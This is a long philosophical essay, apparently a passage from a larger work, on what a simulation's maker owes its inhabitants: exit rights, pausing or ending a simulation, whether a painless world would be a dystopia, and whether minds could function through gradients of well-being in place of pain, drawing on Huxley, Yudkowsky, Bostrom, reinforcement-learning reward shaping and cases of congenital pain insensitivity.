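Bradley and Saad argue that confining an innocent person wrongs them, however much freedom they have inside. Living in a universe you can't leave isn't a wrong in itself, or we would all be wronged. But a maker could let its people out, for example by moving their minds to a painless world or giving them robot bodies in its own world. A right to leave would be valuable for healthy adults, but babies can't use it, and someone delirious with fever may not be able to either. A mother might also stay in a terrible place because her children were there. The maker therefore has to rescue people who can't ask to leave, and let families leave together.

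A maker should also decide in advance what would make it stop the simulation. It might set a limit on how much pain anyone may feel, and halt the world automatically if someone reaches it. Halting a simulation needn't kill anybody. If the maker pauses every process at once and later resumes from the same point, the inhabitants won't notice a gap, even if the maker spends a century working out how to remove the cause of the pain, such as a disease. Because the maker can pause the world, it is much harder to excuse a disaster that it had time to see coming.

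Pausing the world forever is no different from switching it off. Philosophy Bear says that whether this harms the inhabitants depends on whether death is a harm. Epicurus argued that it isn't, since we no longer exist when death comes, but Philosophy Bear expects most people who thought about it carefully to disagree. On the usual explanation, death is bad because it deprives us of the good life we would otherwise have had. Bradley and Saad point out that a digital person who could live indefinitely may then lose far more by dying than we do. Backing everyone up doesn't solve the problem unless the maker eventually runs the backups.

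Switching people off can be merciful if they are in agony and nothing else will help. McMahan says that for some children with terrible congenital conditions, euthanasia may be the only adequate remedy. But a maker that can edit bodies and move minds will almost never be in that position, because it can remove a disease without killing the patients.

The maker might need its computers for something else. If it is short of processing speed, it can run the world more slowly without anyone inside noticing. If it is running out of energy, it can prevent new births and keep the world going until the last inhabitants have died. That would be very sad for those who wanted children, but they would at least live out the lives the maker had given them.

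## Sixth step: whether a painless world would be a bad one

If a maker should prevent serious suffering whenever it can do so without a comparable loss, whether it should build a painless world depends on what would be lost. Many people think the loss would be enormous. In a poll for the BBC series *The Happiness Formula*, 72 per cent said they would not take a legal drug that made them happy, even if it had no side effects. *The End of Suffering* (Power, 2006) reports that 81 per cent wanted the government to aim for the greatest happiness rather than the greatest wealth, so they were not against happiness itself.

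The claim that a painless world would be a dystopia could mean that some painless worlds are bad (the weak form) or that any painless world, however well designed, is worse than a good world with some pain in it (the strong form).

The weak form is true. A maker could create people who feel nothing when their children die, and few of us would call that world a success. But this doesn't support the strong form, because one bad painless world doesn't show that every world needs pain. To defend the strong form, a critic has to name something good that no painless world could contain, then show that it is worth the pain that comes with it and worth more than whatever a painless world could offer instead.

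A critic of a painless world has to say that its inhabitants would be contented but wrong to be. If they were bored or found their lives empty, the world wouldn't be painless, because boredom and emptiness are unpleasant. Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten that people in a perfect world might feel happy and full of meaning while their feelings were "objectively wrong and contemptible".

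The strong form also requires much less pain than its defenders sometimes assume. If it is true because love needs heartbreak, for example, a world with heartbreak but no disease would be good enough.

### *Brave New World*

Critics of painless worlds often cite Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932). Its World State grows people in bottles and sorts them into castes, stunting the lower ones before birth so that they will put up with dull work. It suppresses old books and serious science. Anyone who feels gloomy takes soma, a drug that restores contentment. John, whom the citizens call the Savage because he grew up outside their society, says he wants God, poetry and real danger, and claims "the right to be unhappy". In *It's the End of the World as We Know It and We Feel Fantastic*, Renstrom (2018) agrees with him that people should learn to bear hardship, and that simply abolishing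 it is too easy.

The World State in *Brave New World* is horrible, but it isn't painless. Its citizens take the drug soma because they still get miserable, and its nurseries use electric shocks to teach lower-caste babies to hate books and flowers. Most of what repels readers could also exist in a world full of pain, as slavery and censorship have in ours. If the government stopped stunting embryos, opened the libraries and let anyone leave, and people were still happy, much of the horror would disappear.

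Huxley anticipates this reply. Mustapha Mond, one of the World State's rulers, argues that its features can't be separated. Nobody can have both stable happiness and great tragedy, and contented citizens couldn't even understand *Othello*. David Pearce told Power that these people's lives are flat because of the limitations of soma, since existing stimulants can lift someone's mood while making them more assertive and sometimes sharper. Stimulants are only modest support for his claim, because their effects wear off and they can do harm. Bostrom told her that hatred, jealousy and sadness have natural functions, and that careless planners who removed them could end up with a "sterile Brave New World". He thought that wise enough planners could avoid this, and a superintelligent maker should be wiser than any human planner.

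People who had never been jealous would probably miss something in *Othello*. That is a loss, but it matters far less than sparing the wives whom jealous husbands would otherwise kill.

The Savage's right to be unhappy is a right to choose unhappiness for himself, so he can object if anyone forces soma on him. That right doesn't permit a maker to create other people who will suffer whether they choose to or not.

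### A world without stories

In *Serious Stories* (2009), Yudkowsky considers an argument from fiction that a good life needs a little pain. According to the argument, a world in which nothing ever goes wrong contains no stories worth reading, and if we wouldn't want to read about a world, we wouldn't want to live in it. He finds some support for the first premise in the late work of successful novelists, who in his opinion stop hurting their characters and become unbearable to read.

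The second step is much weaker. Yudkowsky's examples of great stories include the *Iliad* and *Romeo and Juliet*, and very few people would want to live through either. He points out that most of us haven't had to dodge assassins and don't find our lives emptier for it. Good stories and good lives evidently require different things, so a world that is dull to read about could still be a wonderful place to live.

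Yudkowsky also suggests that stories may need striving rather than pain. Readers could enjoy a novel about two mathematicians racing to prove the same theorem, even if they knew the loser would be perfectly content. Happiness may make weak fiction partly because of how humans are built. A novice can cause agony in seconds with one kick, but nobody can make another person feel equally good so quickly. A maker could create people whose pleasures were as intense and varied as our pains, and their greatest stories might not be tragedies.

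Alexander thinks a fair test of a utopia is whether anyone can write a good story set there, and he isn't sure he could write one set in the world of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*. This suggests that nobody has yet imagined such a world in convincing detail. But a medieval monk would have struggled to write a convincing story about a modern office, so the difficulty is poor evidence that no such world would be worth living in.

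### Love and grief

The critic has a better argument from love than from fiction. Emotions can fit or fail to fit what they are about. Fear fits a charging bull, and grief seems to fit the death of someone you love. If a father learned that his son had died and went on cheerfully eating his lunch, we would doubt that he had loved him. So if love requires that loss hurts, perhaps nobody in a painless world loves anyone.

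But love requires at most that the father *would* grieve if his son died. He can love his son for eighty years without grieving for him once, as long as the son outlives him. A maker could keep love in its world by removing the losses instead of the capacity for grief, for instance by preventing disease and letting people live as long as they wish. This wouldn't work for every loss, because people fall out of love, and a maker can't stop that without controlling their feelings. If being left has to hurt, a strictly painless world can't include romantic love as we know it.

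It isn't obvious that grief has to hurt. A widow's grief has many parts. She keeps her husband's letters, wants to talk about him, no longer cares about the holiday they had planned, and is in pain. The other parts show how much he mattered to her, and it is hard to say why she would love him less if they came without the pain. And if she can remember him with pleasure after twenty years, we don't think she has stopped loving him, though the loss is just as great. The critic can reply that she had to hurt at first. That may be true of human beings, but we have much less reason to believe it of every possible mind that loves.

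Even if grief has to hurt, the fact that it is the right response to a death is no reason to cause one. Guilt is the fitting response to betraying a friend, but we don't think the world needs more betrayals so that people can feel guilty. It would be monstrous for a maker to let a child die so that her parents could have the right emotion. The argument does show that a world with death but no grief would be disturbing, so a maker that wants to get rid of grief should first get rid of death.

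### The aliens in *Three Worlds Collide*

In Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), humans must decide whether to give up pain. A human starship meets the Superhappies, a more advanced species that has abolished its own suffering and shares the feelings of others, including their pain. The Superhappies propose to remove bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles from human life, and in return they will learn to enjoy art and humour. A third species eats its own conscious children. Under a compromise between all three, everyone will produce extra infants and eat them before they become conscious.

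The human commander, Akon, objects that the Superhappies suffer out of sympathy, so they must also think pain is sometimes better than its absence. Their negotiator answers that they feel others' pain only because they can share feelings in general. If they met a species they couldn't help, they would replace their sympathetic pain with an urge to relieve suffering. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks caring about people has to hurt. We want a surgeon to be determined to help us, but she couldn't help if she doubled up in pain whenever we did.

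In one ending the humans submit, though many kill themselves first and some parents kill their children. In the other, the crew blows up a star to cut the Superhappies off from Earth, killing most of the fifteen billion people who live around that star. Yudkowsky published the story in instalments, and announced in *Three Worlds Decide* that the second ending would become the true one only if a reader thought of it in time. Several readers proposed destroying the star.

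The humans who resist are easy to sympathise with, but their resistance is weak evidence that a painless world would be bad. The Superhappies would impose the change by force, and it includes eating infants and turning living people into something they are terrified of becoming. A maker that starts a new painless world needn't do any of this.

The Superhappies' best argument does apply to a new world. Human adults have complicated theories about why pain is valuable, but the negotiator says that human children in pain don't think about what it means and only call for it to stop. Akon is left wondering why people in his society only partly numb a broken finger when a ten-year-old is screaming from the pain.

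### Achievement and purpose

Climbing Everest is an achievement partly because climbers can fail, but failing doesn't have to involve suffering. A chess player can try hard and lose, and a maker could design her to find losing merely less enjoyable than winning.

Some people want more to be at stake. Alexander's favourite passages in *Deep Utopia* briefly mention zones without the utopia's safety systems, where a climber who fell into a crevasse would die. Death can be instant and painless, so even this risk doesn't strictly require suffering. The critic may say that the climb is admirable only if the climber is afraid. At best, this justifies letting people make frightening climbs if they want to. It doesn't justify suffering that has no part in the climb, such as disease.

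Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is mainly about a different threat to achievement. If superintelligent machines can do everything better than we can, nobody needs our efforts, a condition he calls "post-instrumentality". Hammerton (2024) explains in a review that Bostrom thinks losing our jobs to machines would be a relatively superficial problem, because we could develop a culture of hobbies, art and conversation. The deeper problem is that even self-improvement would become unnecessary, because tiny robots could exercise our bodies while we slept and machines could write new skills into our brains.

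Bostrom offers several ways to have a purpose in such a world. Machines could set us tasks that use all our abilities, which he calls "artificial purpose". Friends could also give one another purposes, and Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* describes his example of a friend who needs you, personally, to do something. Alexander finds the more elaborate versions gimmicky, such as a person who pledges to be sad unless someone else climbs Everest. That pledge also brings suffering back. Traditions are more promising, because a robot can't honour your grandmother's last request in your place if she wanted her own descendants to remember her.

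People don't necessarily care less when the stakes are small. Kirkus Reviews cites Bostrom's observation that more people cheer a goal in a football match than the eradication of a disease. Alexander doubts that sport would survive, though, because a weightlifting contest would have little suspense if a computer could predict exactly how much everyone would lift after a year of perfect training. A maker could preserve the suspense by not telling people the predictions.

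There is also a philosophical objection based on Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life requires orienting yourself towards the good in a way that produces value. People whom nobody needs may be unable to do that. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good things around us. He adds that if such lives did lack some meaning, their beauty and pleasure might make up for it. Hammerton complains that Bostrom doesn't say how to weigh meaning against pleasure. Anyone who defends the strong dystopia claim has the same problem, since they must show that the lost meaning is worth more than everything people would gain.

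But these worries are about machines that leave us nothing to do, and a painless world doesn't need such machines. A maker could prevent suffering and still leave people to discover physics for themselves, settle their disputes and teach their children to read. If they designed a bridge badly, it would fall and they would have to build another, but nobody would be in agony.

### The religious case

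Some religious writers think that removing suffering would remove something essential from human life. Scott Raines (2023), in Deseret News, argues against Pearce by drawing on C. S. Lewis's *The Problem of Pain*. Lewis thought that the order of nature and free will always make suffering possible, and that if you try to exclude that possibility, "you find that you have excluded life itself". Raines accepts a duty to relieve suffering and to prevent it where possible, but he objects to making its complete abolition an overriding goal, which he thinks would leave life without meaning and therefore without joy.

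His most moving example is a couple in Michigan who continued a pregnancy knowing their conjoined twins would not survive. He says a pain-free world would have no place for them. But their decision is admirable because they valued their children's short lives enough to accept the pain, not because it was painful. If a maker had let the twins grow up healthy, their parents could have loved them just as much.

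Lewis gives a reason to expect accidents and wrongdoing in any world with laws of nature and free people. But a maker that designs minds can decide how much accidents and betrayals hurt, so we need a further argument to show that such a world must include suffering.

Renstrom quotes a Catholic ethicist, Father Tadeusz Pacholczyk, who says that without suffering our innermost selves would remain incomplete. This resembles Hick's idea of soul-making, but it faces an extra difficulty as a defence of the strong dystopia claim. Christians traditionally hope for a heaven without suffering, and they don't think heaven is worse than a good world with some pain in it. So they can't consistently say that every painless world is worse than such a world. They can say that people need to suffer before they reach heaven, but if a baby who dies can enjoy heaven without having learned anything from suffering,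 then not everyone needs to.

### The reversal test

We may value pain partly because of status quo bias, which De Brigard suspected leads people to refuse the experience machine. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) illustrates the bias with a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Of those with the more reliable supply, 60 per cent chose to keep it and 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the less reliable supply, 58 per cent chose to keep it and 6 per cent chose the more reliable one.

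Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. If someone thinks it would be bad to reduce a certain quantity, we ask them whether it would be good to increase it. If they think that would be bad too, they are saying that the present amount is about right. That is unlikely for something that could have had many different values, so they need to give a reason for believing it. For example, someone may think that our lives would become shallow if bereavement hurt half as much, but hardly anyone will say that it would be better if it hurt twice as much.

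Bostrom and Ord consider four reasons a critic might give for keeping things as they are. Applied to pain, these are that evolution may already have found the best amount, that the change may be too burdensome, that it may be too risky, and that it may replace us with different people. Evolution is a poor guide because it shaped pain to help our genes spread, not to make our lives go well. The objections about burden and replacement don't apply to a maker planning a new world, who has no old world to convert and no existing people to replace.

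Risk is a better explanation. Renstrom quotes Francis Fukuyama's warning that human traits are so interlinked that nobody can predict the result of changing one. Yudkowsky similarly worries that if we delete enough of human nature, what remains might collapse into something that simply maximises pleasure. Even a superintelligent maker should therefore alter minds cautiously. But the risk comes from not knowing how to remove pain safely, so it is no reason to think pain is good.

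Bostrom and Ord add a second version of the test to account for drawbacks and risks, and we can adapt it to grief. Suppose a chemical gets into the water and makes every bereavement hurt twice as much, and doctors respond with a permanent treatment that brings grief back to normal. Years later the chemical disappears, so grief then hurts half as much as it does today. If we wouldn't poison the water to bring back the old level, we seem to think the lower level is better, even allowing for what might go wrong.

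Neither version refutes the strong dystopia claim, because halving grief is a much smaller change than abolishing suffering. Bostrom and Ord say the test tends to be less decisive for very large changes. A critic can agree that we suffer far too much and still think a little suffering is better than none. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord believe, and that they overlooked a way for critics to answer it.

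We can test the strong claim more directly by starting in the painless world. Imagine people who have friends, work and children but have never suffered. One of them proposes introducing grief because it would deepen their love for one another. The others would probably think this was insane. If we wouldn't urge them to accept the proposal, it seems that we want to keep grief because we already have it.

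A critic can reply that these people's tastes come from their world, just as ours come from ours. They may have their own status quo bias and may not know what they are missing. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, our distant relatives, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could never have foreseen poetry or humour. People who have never grieved may likewise be unable to see what grief would give them, but we may also be unable to see what life is like for people who never suffer.

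So neither group is a neutral judge, and a maker can't settle the matter by asking them. Still, the painless people have one advantage. They refuse grief because it is horrible, and we already know that it is. We would have to persuade them that it has a benefit that outweighs this, and it is hard to say what the benefit is if they already love one another.

We have already given up one kind of pain, the pain of surgery. When anaesthesia arrived in the nineteenth century, Power reports, Zurich outlawed it because the city's leaders thought pain was an intended punishment for original sin. Charles Meigs, a professor of obstetrics, thought labour pains were a desirable expression of the life force. Surgeons have since operated painlessly on millions of people, and almost nobody wants to go back. That may be because we are used to anaesthetics, but many of the people who first welcomed them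 had grown up without them. Surgical pain is an easier case than grief, though, because few people ever thought it strengthened anyone's love for their family.

### Keeping some of the pain

Someone who isn't convinced by the painless world can still want to remove most of the suffering in ours. Yudkowsky is drawn to this option, which he calls "the path of courage". He would keep the pain that stops you putting your finger in a fire, the guilt you would feel if you put a friend's finger there, and the pain of a broken leg or of breaking up with a lover. He would remove the kind of pain that destroys a mind, along with starvation, AIDS, child sexual abuse, and the exhaustion and daily drudgery that drive some people to think of suicide. He would also make people stronger, so that the remaining pain frightened them less.

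Yudkowsky isn't sure this is the right place to stop. He admits he hasn't tried living both ways and may just be afraid of a bigger change. Children who grew up without cancer or slavery might see heartbreak as the worst thing left in the world and want to abolish it too. He doesn't know whether there would be any point in stopping them.

The path of courage also leaves people with some pain they never chose. Another option is to remove only involuntary suffering. One reader of *Three Worlds Decide* suggested switching off everyone's capacity for pain by default but letting each person switch it on. That would protect children who are too young to see any value in pain, and adults who wanted to grieve still could. It would also give the Savage his right to be unhappy without making anyone else unhappy. Childbirth already works a little like this in many hospitals, where doctors offer pain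 relief and some women decline it.

A critic may say that optional pain isn't serious enough. If a man can switch off his heartbreak whenever it gets too bad, perhaps he isn't really heartbroken. Alexander raises a similar problem about the dangerous zones in *Deep Utopia*. Suppose a climber falls into a crevasse and shouts that he regrets his choice and wants to be saved. If the machines always rescue people who ask, he was never in much danger, but if they don't, he dies begging for help they could easily give. Alexander suggests that climbers might agree on a safe word beforehand, and wonders whether the law should allow zones without one.

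A benevolent maker should rescue the climber, even though this would take away some of the danger he wanted, because he would lose far more by dying. The maker could be more flexible about milder suffering. It could, for example, let a widow commit herself to three months of ordinary grief, with no way to switch it off early unless she was in danger of breaking down. Her grief would then be as serious as the critic could reasonably ask. The maker would have to make sure her family didn't pressure her into it, since people might come to treat three months of misery as the minimum proof of love.

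The state people start in also matters. An adult who has never suffered can try an hour of sadness and then decide whether to continue, but a baby born with the capacity for agony can't decide to switch it off.

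## Seventh step: whether minds could live well without pain

A maker that creates people who never feel agony has to be sure that they can manage without it. Pain makes people avoid injury and protect the parts of the body that are already hurt. If nothing else could do this, people in a painless world would walk on broken legs and lean on hot stoves. They wouldn't suffer, but many would lose their hands or die young.

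### What pain does

When a woman touches a hot pan, the pain lets her locate the damage, interrupts whatever she was thinking about, makes her more careful with pans, and makes her keep the burnt hand still while it heals. In *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, Nesse and Schulkin (2019) add that pain can alert other people to danger. They also point out that the nerve signals of nociception often protect us before anything hurts, by making us fidget and shift our weight so that steady pressure doesn't damage our skin and joints.

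A system can signal damage without an unpleasant feeling, just as a fuel gauge signals low fuel without one. Capturing attention doesn't seem to require an unpleasant feeling either, since hearing your own name across a crowded room captures it painlessly. Pain may even capture too much attention. *The control of tonic pain by active relief learning* notes that people in lasting pain pay less attention to a range of other tasks. Those tasks could include working out how to stop the pain.

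*Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* describes standard models in which an animal learns from prediction errors, the differences between what it expected and what it got. An outcome can be worse than expected and still be pleasant, so it is at least possible to learn caution without pain.

Enforcing rest is the hardest of pain's jobs to do painlessly. A woman who knows that her hand is burnt, but doesn't mind, may still use it to cook dinner. She needs a motive to protect the hand that is stronger than her motives for using it.

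### Mancini's hypothesis and gradients of well-being

In *Riley-Day Syndrome, brain stimulation and the genetic engineering of a world without pain*, Mancini (1990) proposed that this motive needn't be unpleasant. He hypothesized that a mind that felt only varying degrees of pleasure could do everything adaptive that ours does with pleasure and pain. He thought genetic changes might take thousands of years to produce such minds, but that within a few years engineers could develop a "brain pacemaker" that would act on deep parts of the brain from outside the skull, though nobody has yet built one that makes a mind painless.

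David Pearce has a similar idea, which he calls "gradients of well-being". Tomasik (2014) explains in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* that people would act on the differences between more and less intense good experiences. Suppose 0 is a neutral feeling and the cook is normally at +70. Touching the pan takes her down to +20. Afterwards she is at +50 while she rests her hand and +30 while she uses it. She has a reason to let go of the pan and to rest her hand, though she never feels bad. If she stayed at +70 whatever happened, she would have no reason to do either.

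The computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, whose lecture notes Tomasik cites, warns that if repairing an injury were rewarding, an agent would injure itself to make repairs. The cook has no such incentive, because resting a burnt hand (+50) is worse than having a healthy one (+70). A careless maker could create that incentive by rewarding only her recovery from +20 to +50 and ignoring the earlier drop.

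A more basic worry is that the drop itself might hurt. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) presents a computer model in which feeling good or bad depends on how quickly something inside the system is changing, not on its level. In the model, an injury hurts more the more it harms the body. If our feelings worked like that, the cook's drop to +20 would be painful even if we called the new level positive. But someone who walks home contentedly after a thrilling concert has also had a large drop, without suffering. Other drops do hurt, such as a bitter disappointment, so the maker would have to design minds in which large drops felt more like the walk home.

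### Adding a constant to every reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, where a reward is a number. Tomasik uses this to ask whether behaviour depends on some rewards being negative.

Suppose a program controls a body with a sprained ankle and has exactly ten days to live. It can rest for three days, with a reward of −2 a day, and then have seven healthy days at 0, for a total of −6. Or it can keep walking on the ankle and get −1 on each of the ten days, for a total of −10, so resting is better by 4. If we add 5 to every day's reward, resting totals 44 and walking totals 40. Resting is still better by 4, and no day scores below 3.

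This works for any constant *c*. If *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward on day *t* and the life lasts *T* days, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t + c) = Tc + \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Every plan gains the same amount, *Tc*, so the best plan stays the best. That stops being true if the program can affect how long it lives. Suppose it can also rest for two days and then die, and that the time after its death counts as 0.

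| Plan | Original total | Total with 5 added to each day |
|---|---|---|
| Rest, then recover | −6 | 44 |
| Keep walking | −10 | 40 |
| Rest for two days, then die | −4 | 6 |

Dying early is the best plan under the original rewards, but it is by far the worst after the change, because each extra day of life is then worth having.

Replacing penalties with rewards can also do harm. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) describes a program that has to reach a goal on a grid and gets −1 for every step. If each step earns +1 instead, the best policy is to avoid the goal, because reaching it ends the rewards. Similarly, people who enjoyed every minute of searching for a cure might have a reason not to find it.

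There is a way to correct this. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects constant shifts to a method of adding rewards that leaves the best policy unchanged. The method implies that the last step should earn an extra

$$\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

instead of *c*, where *γ* is how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. If *c* is 5 and *γ* is 0.9, the extra is 50, which is as much as getting 5 on that step and on every later step for ever. A maker should pay this bonus for finding the cure but not for dying, since anyone who got it for dying would be as willing to die as before.

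Even when the best policy stays the same, the program may learn it differently. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) reports that lowering all the rewards makes programs explore more, while raising them makes programs favor actions they have already tried. If a program starts by predicting zero reward and every reward is positive, the first action it tries turns out better than predicted, so it tends to repeat that action. The maker could correct for this by giving its people higher initial expectations.

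### Whether the change would remove any pain

The example shows that good decisions don't require negative numbers, but it is much weaker evidence that they don't require pain. Schubert says that if the program's behaviour hasn't changed, an injured robot would still yell for help, so the pain would not seem to have gone away. Tomasik adds that a computer stores a negative number as a string of 0s and 1s like any other, and that it would be absurd for happiness to depend on a minus sign.

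Functionalists should agree, because they think a state that does everything pain does is pain, whatever number the maker assigns it. To remove the pain, the maker has to change what an injury does to the person. The cook on +20 should want to let go of the pan, but she shouldn't be screaming or desperate for the experience to end.

It is hard to say where bad feelings begin. Tomasik considers the idea that an experience is bad if you would rather have no experience in its place, which fits the program that prefers to die early. He objects that pain would still feel different from pleasure even if he knew exactly when he would die. But the test doesn't require anyone to control the length of their life. We can ask whether the cook would choose to be unconscious for the next minute if everything else stayed the same. Most people would say yes before surgery and no during a pleasant but slightly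 dull walk.

Some computer simulations count against Mancini's view. Agarwal and Edelman (2020), in *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, cite simulated evolution in which positive feelings alone motivated agents less well than a combination of positive feelings after success and negative feelings after failure. This is a good reason to doubt that rewards for success alone are enough to motivate a mind. It is less clearly a problem for gradients of well-being, where failure also lowers well-being.

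Agarwal and Edelman propose building a mind that keeps the negative signals but doesn't identify with the self that has them. They think its unpleasant experiences would not amount to suffering if it identified instead with bare awareness, as some Buddhist meditators aim to do. This is far more speculative than gradients, and a maker that got it wrong would create people who suffer as much as we do.

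Happiness may also trade off against learning. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) simulated agents that got used to their rewards and compared those rewards with other standards. These agents learned faster than agents that did neither, but they were less happy. In nature, slow learners may starve or lose out to fast ones. A maker can protect its people from both, so it could make them happier even if they then took an extra week to learn to cook.

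### People born without pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain, and many of them come to serious harm. *Clinical and genetic characteristics of three patients with congenital insensitivity to pain* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) looked at 181 patients with a form of the condition that also stops people sweating. Of these, 75 per cent injured themselves, for example by biting their tongues or fingers, 64 per cent had broken bones or deformed joints, and 24 per cent had recurrent or severe infections. One two-year-old boy dislocated his hip by jumping off a table and kept moving his legs as if nothing had happened. A seven-year-old girl went to hospital with a broken leg a week after wrenching her ankle, and only because her foot was still swollen.

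These figures don't isolate the effect of lacking pain, because 75 per cent of the patients also had an intellectual disability. Deaths are even harder to interpret, because children with the condition also can't sweat and can die of overheating, which has nothing to do with pain. *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* reports that nearly 20 per cent of affected children used to die before the age of three, though survival has improved considerably.

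Other forms of the condition give clearer evidence. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes three sisters aged 15, 5 and 3 who sweated normally. They had burns, bone infections and amputated toes, and had bitten off the tips of their tongues. Their family or doctors noticed one broken shoulder because it swelled and one broken shin because the girl limped. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* covers five people with another form, of whom three had lost the tip of the tongue and three had broken limbs.

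So a maker that deleted pain from human beings would harm them badly. Mancini's example, Riley-Day syndrome, also leaves people with little or no ability to feel pain. It is a poor model for the minds he imagined, who would still notice an injury and want to avoid it. The sisters lacked pain and had nothing in its place. Their injuries show that human beings need something that makes them notice and avoid harm, but they don't show that it has to hurt.

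### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, has done much better. Doctors discovered her insensitivity when she was 66, after a thumb operation that is normally very painful. She rated her pain at zero out of ten. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019), in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*, report that she often noticed a burn only when she smelled her own flesh. She had broken a wrist without pain and needed a new hip for severe joint damage that had never hurt. Very hot chilli peppers gave her only a "pleasant glow". At 70 she scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression. Habib and colleagues describe her as happy and optimistic, and she told them she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

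She has a common variant of *FAAH*, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She also has a small deletion in a neighbouring gene, *FAAH-OUT*. Her blood contained 70 per cent more anandamide than that of four other people. Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues later made a similar deletion in human cells and found that it roughly halved the activity of *FAAH* (*Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, 2023).

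Copying her biology would be difficult. Mikaeili and colleagues found 797 genes that were at least twice as active in her skin cells as in other people's, and 348 that were less than half as active. Drug companies have tried to block the FAAH enzyme directly, but none of the drugs has reached patients outside trials. Mice without the *FAAH* gene feel less pain but still feel some.

Cameron's case shows that someone can live happily into old age with almost no pain or anxiety, but a single case can't show how often such a life would go well. Her wounds heal unusually fast, which may have protected her from the worst effects of her burns. She has also lived among people who feel pain and in a country with good hospitals. Some people like her may never have come to a doctor's attention because they are fine, and others may have died of an unnoticed injury as children.

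She still had unpleasant experiences. A single dose of morphine after her hip operation left her vomiting for two days. She forgets words mid-sentence, and Habib and colleagues link her memory lapses to the same genetic changes. Her case is good evidence that people can manage with much less suffering than usual, though weaker evidence that they can manage without any.

### Feeling pain without minding it

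The woman who smiled when investigators pricked her palm had pain asymbolia, which shows that the sensation of pain can occur without the unpleasantness. She held her hand out for more, which suggests that the sensation alone isn't enough to protect people. Mancini could reply that the woman had lost the unpleasant motive to protect herself without gaining a pleasant one to replace it.

Her case proves less than it seems to, because asymbolia normally follows brain damage, which might also stop people recognising danger, and someone who doesn't recognise a threat has no reason to move. A review of Nikola Grahek's *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a patient with almost the opposite problem. After damage to a different part of his brain, he felt burning pain in his left hand and pulled it back whenever he saw something coming towards it, though nothing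 had touched him. The two cases suggest that the brain handles the sensation, the threat and the urge to withdraw at least partly separately. A maker designing a brain from scratch might therefore leave out the agony but keep a vivid sense of threat and a strong urge to withdraw.

### Whether pleasure needs contrast

Many people think we can enjoy pleasure only because we know pain. If they are right, a painless world would gradually come to feel neutral, and nobody there would appreciate being free of pain.

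The best evidence for this is hedonic adaptation, our tendency to get used to changes in our lives. Dubey and colleagues describe how quickly people adjust to a higher standard of living. Adaptation explains why a better flat stops being exciting, but it doesn't explain why anyone would need an experience worse than boredom to enjoy it. A rise in wellbeing from +50 to +70 is also a contrast. People also seem to return to different levels of wellbeing. Tomasik notes that some people endure chronic depression while others are often satisfied, and a maker could choose a level well above zero for everyone.

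Pleasure doesn't seem to need pain for contrast. If it did, people in constant pain should enjoy their good moments most, but they seem to enjoy them less. Leknes and Tracey (2008), in *A common neurobiology for pain and pleasure*, report that pain and reward inhibit each other in the brain, so ongoing pain tends to dull pleasure. Relief from pain can be wonderful, but few people would agree to a migraine to feel it, and it is only one pleasure among many.

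We also don't seem to need one feeling to recognise its opposite. *Case Report* describes a 37-year-old woman, born unable to feel pain, who developed nerve pain after giving birth and readily called it pain. Her case doesn't settle the matter, since she had presumably had other unpleasant experiences, but it makes it less plausible that someone would have to be hurt before they could enjoy a meal.

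Cameron's case also counts against the contrast argument. She has felt almost no pain, anxiety or depression, but she is cheerful rather than indifferent. However, her questionnaires measured her distress, not how much she enjoyed things. High mood can also be dangerous, as when people in a manic episode feel elated while spending their savings. A maker would need to give its people high moods that still fell when something went wrong.

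### Worlds in which the maker controls injury

Evolution had to protect bodies that could break, and it had to work with poor information. Nesse and Schulkin explain much of our useless pain by the smoke detector principle. Suppose that a protective response costs an animal *C*, that failing to respond to a real injury costs *L*, and that *p* is the chance that the injury is real. Responding is worthwhile whenever

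$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If missing an injury does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, an animal should respond to any sign of injury with more than a 1 per cent chance of being real. Just above that threshold, about 99 alarms in every 100 are false. Responding this readily helps the animal's genes spread, even if the animal spends much of its life in pain without an injury.

A maker can know exactly what is happening to every body in its world, so it doesn't need false alarms. According to *Homeostasis after injury*, the brain has to infer how bad the damage is and how well it is healing, and pain may come from this process. The maker could remove that uncertainty by letting people know, for example, that an injured ankle will be ready to walk on by Thursday.

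More importantly, the maker decides whether there are injuries at all. It could make skin that doesn't burn, or bones that mend in a minute. It could move a child's hand away from the stove by reflex before any damage. The sisters bit off the tips of their tongues because human teeth can cut through a human tongue, and the maker can change that. People could still fall off a mountain and have to start climbing again from the bottom, which would give them a reason to be careful. In our world, an engineer who wanted to abolish pain would first have to find a replacement that worked on fragile bodies, and someone could lose a leg if the engineer made a mistake.

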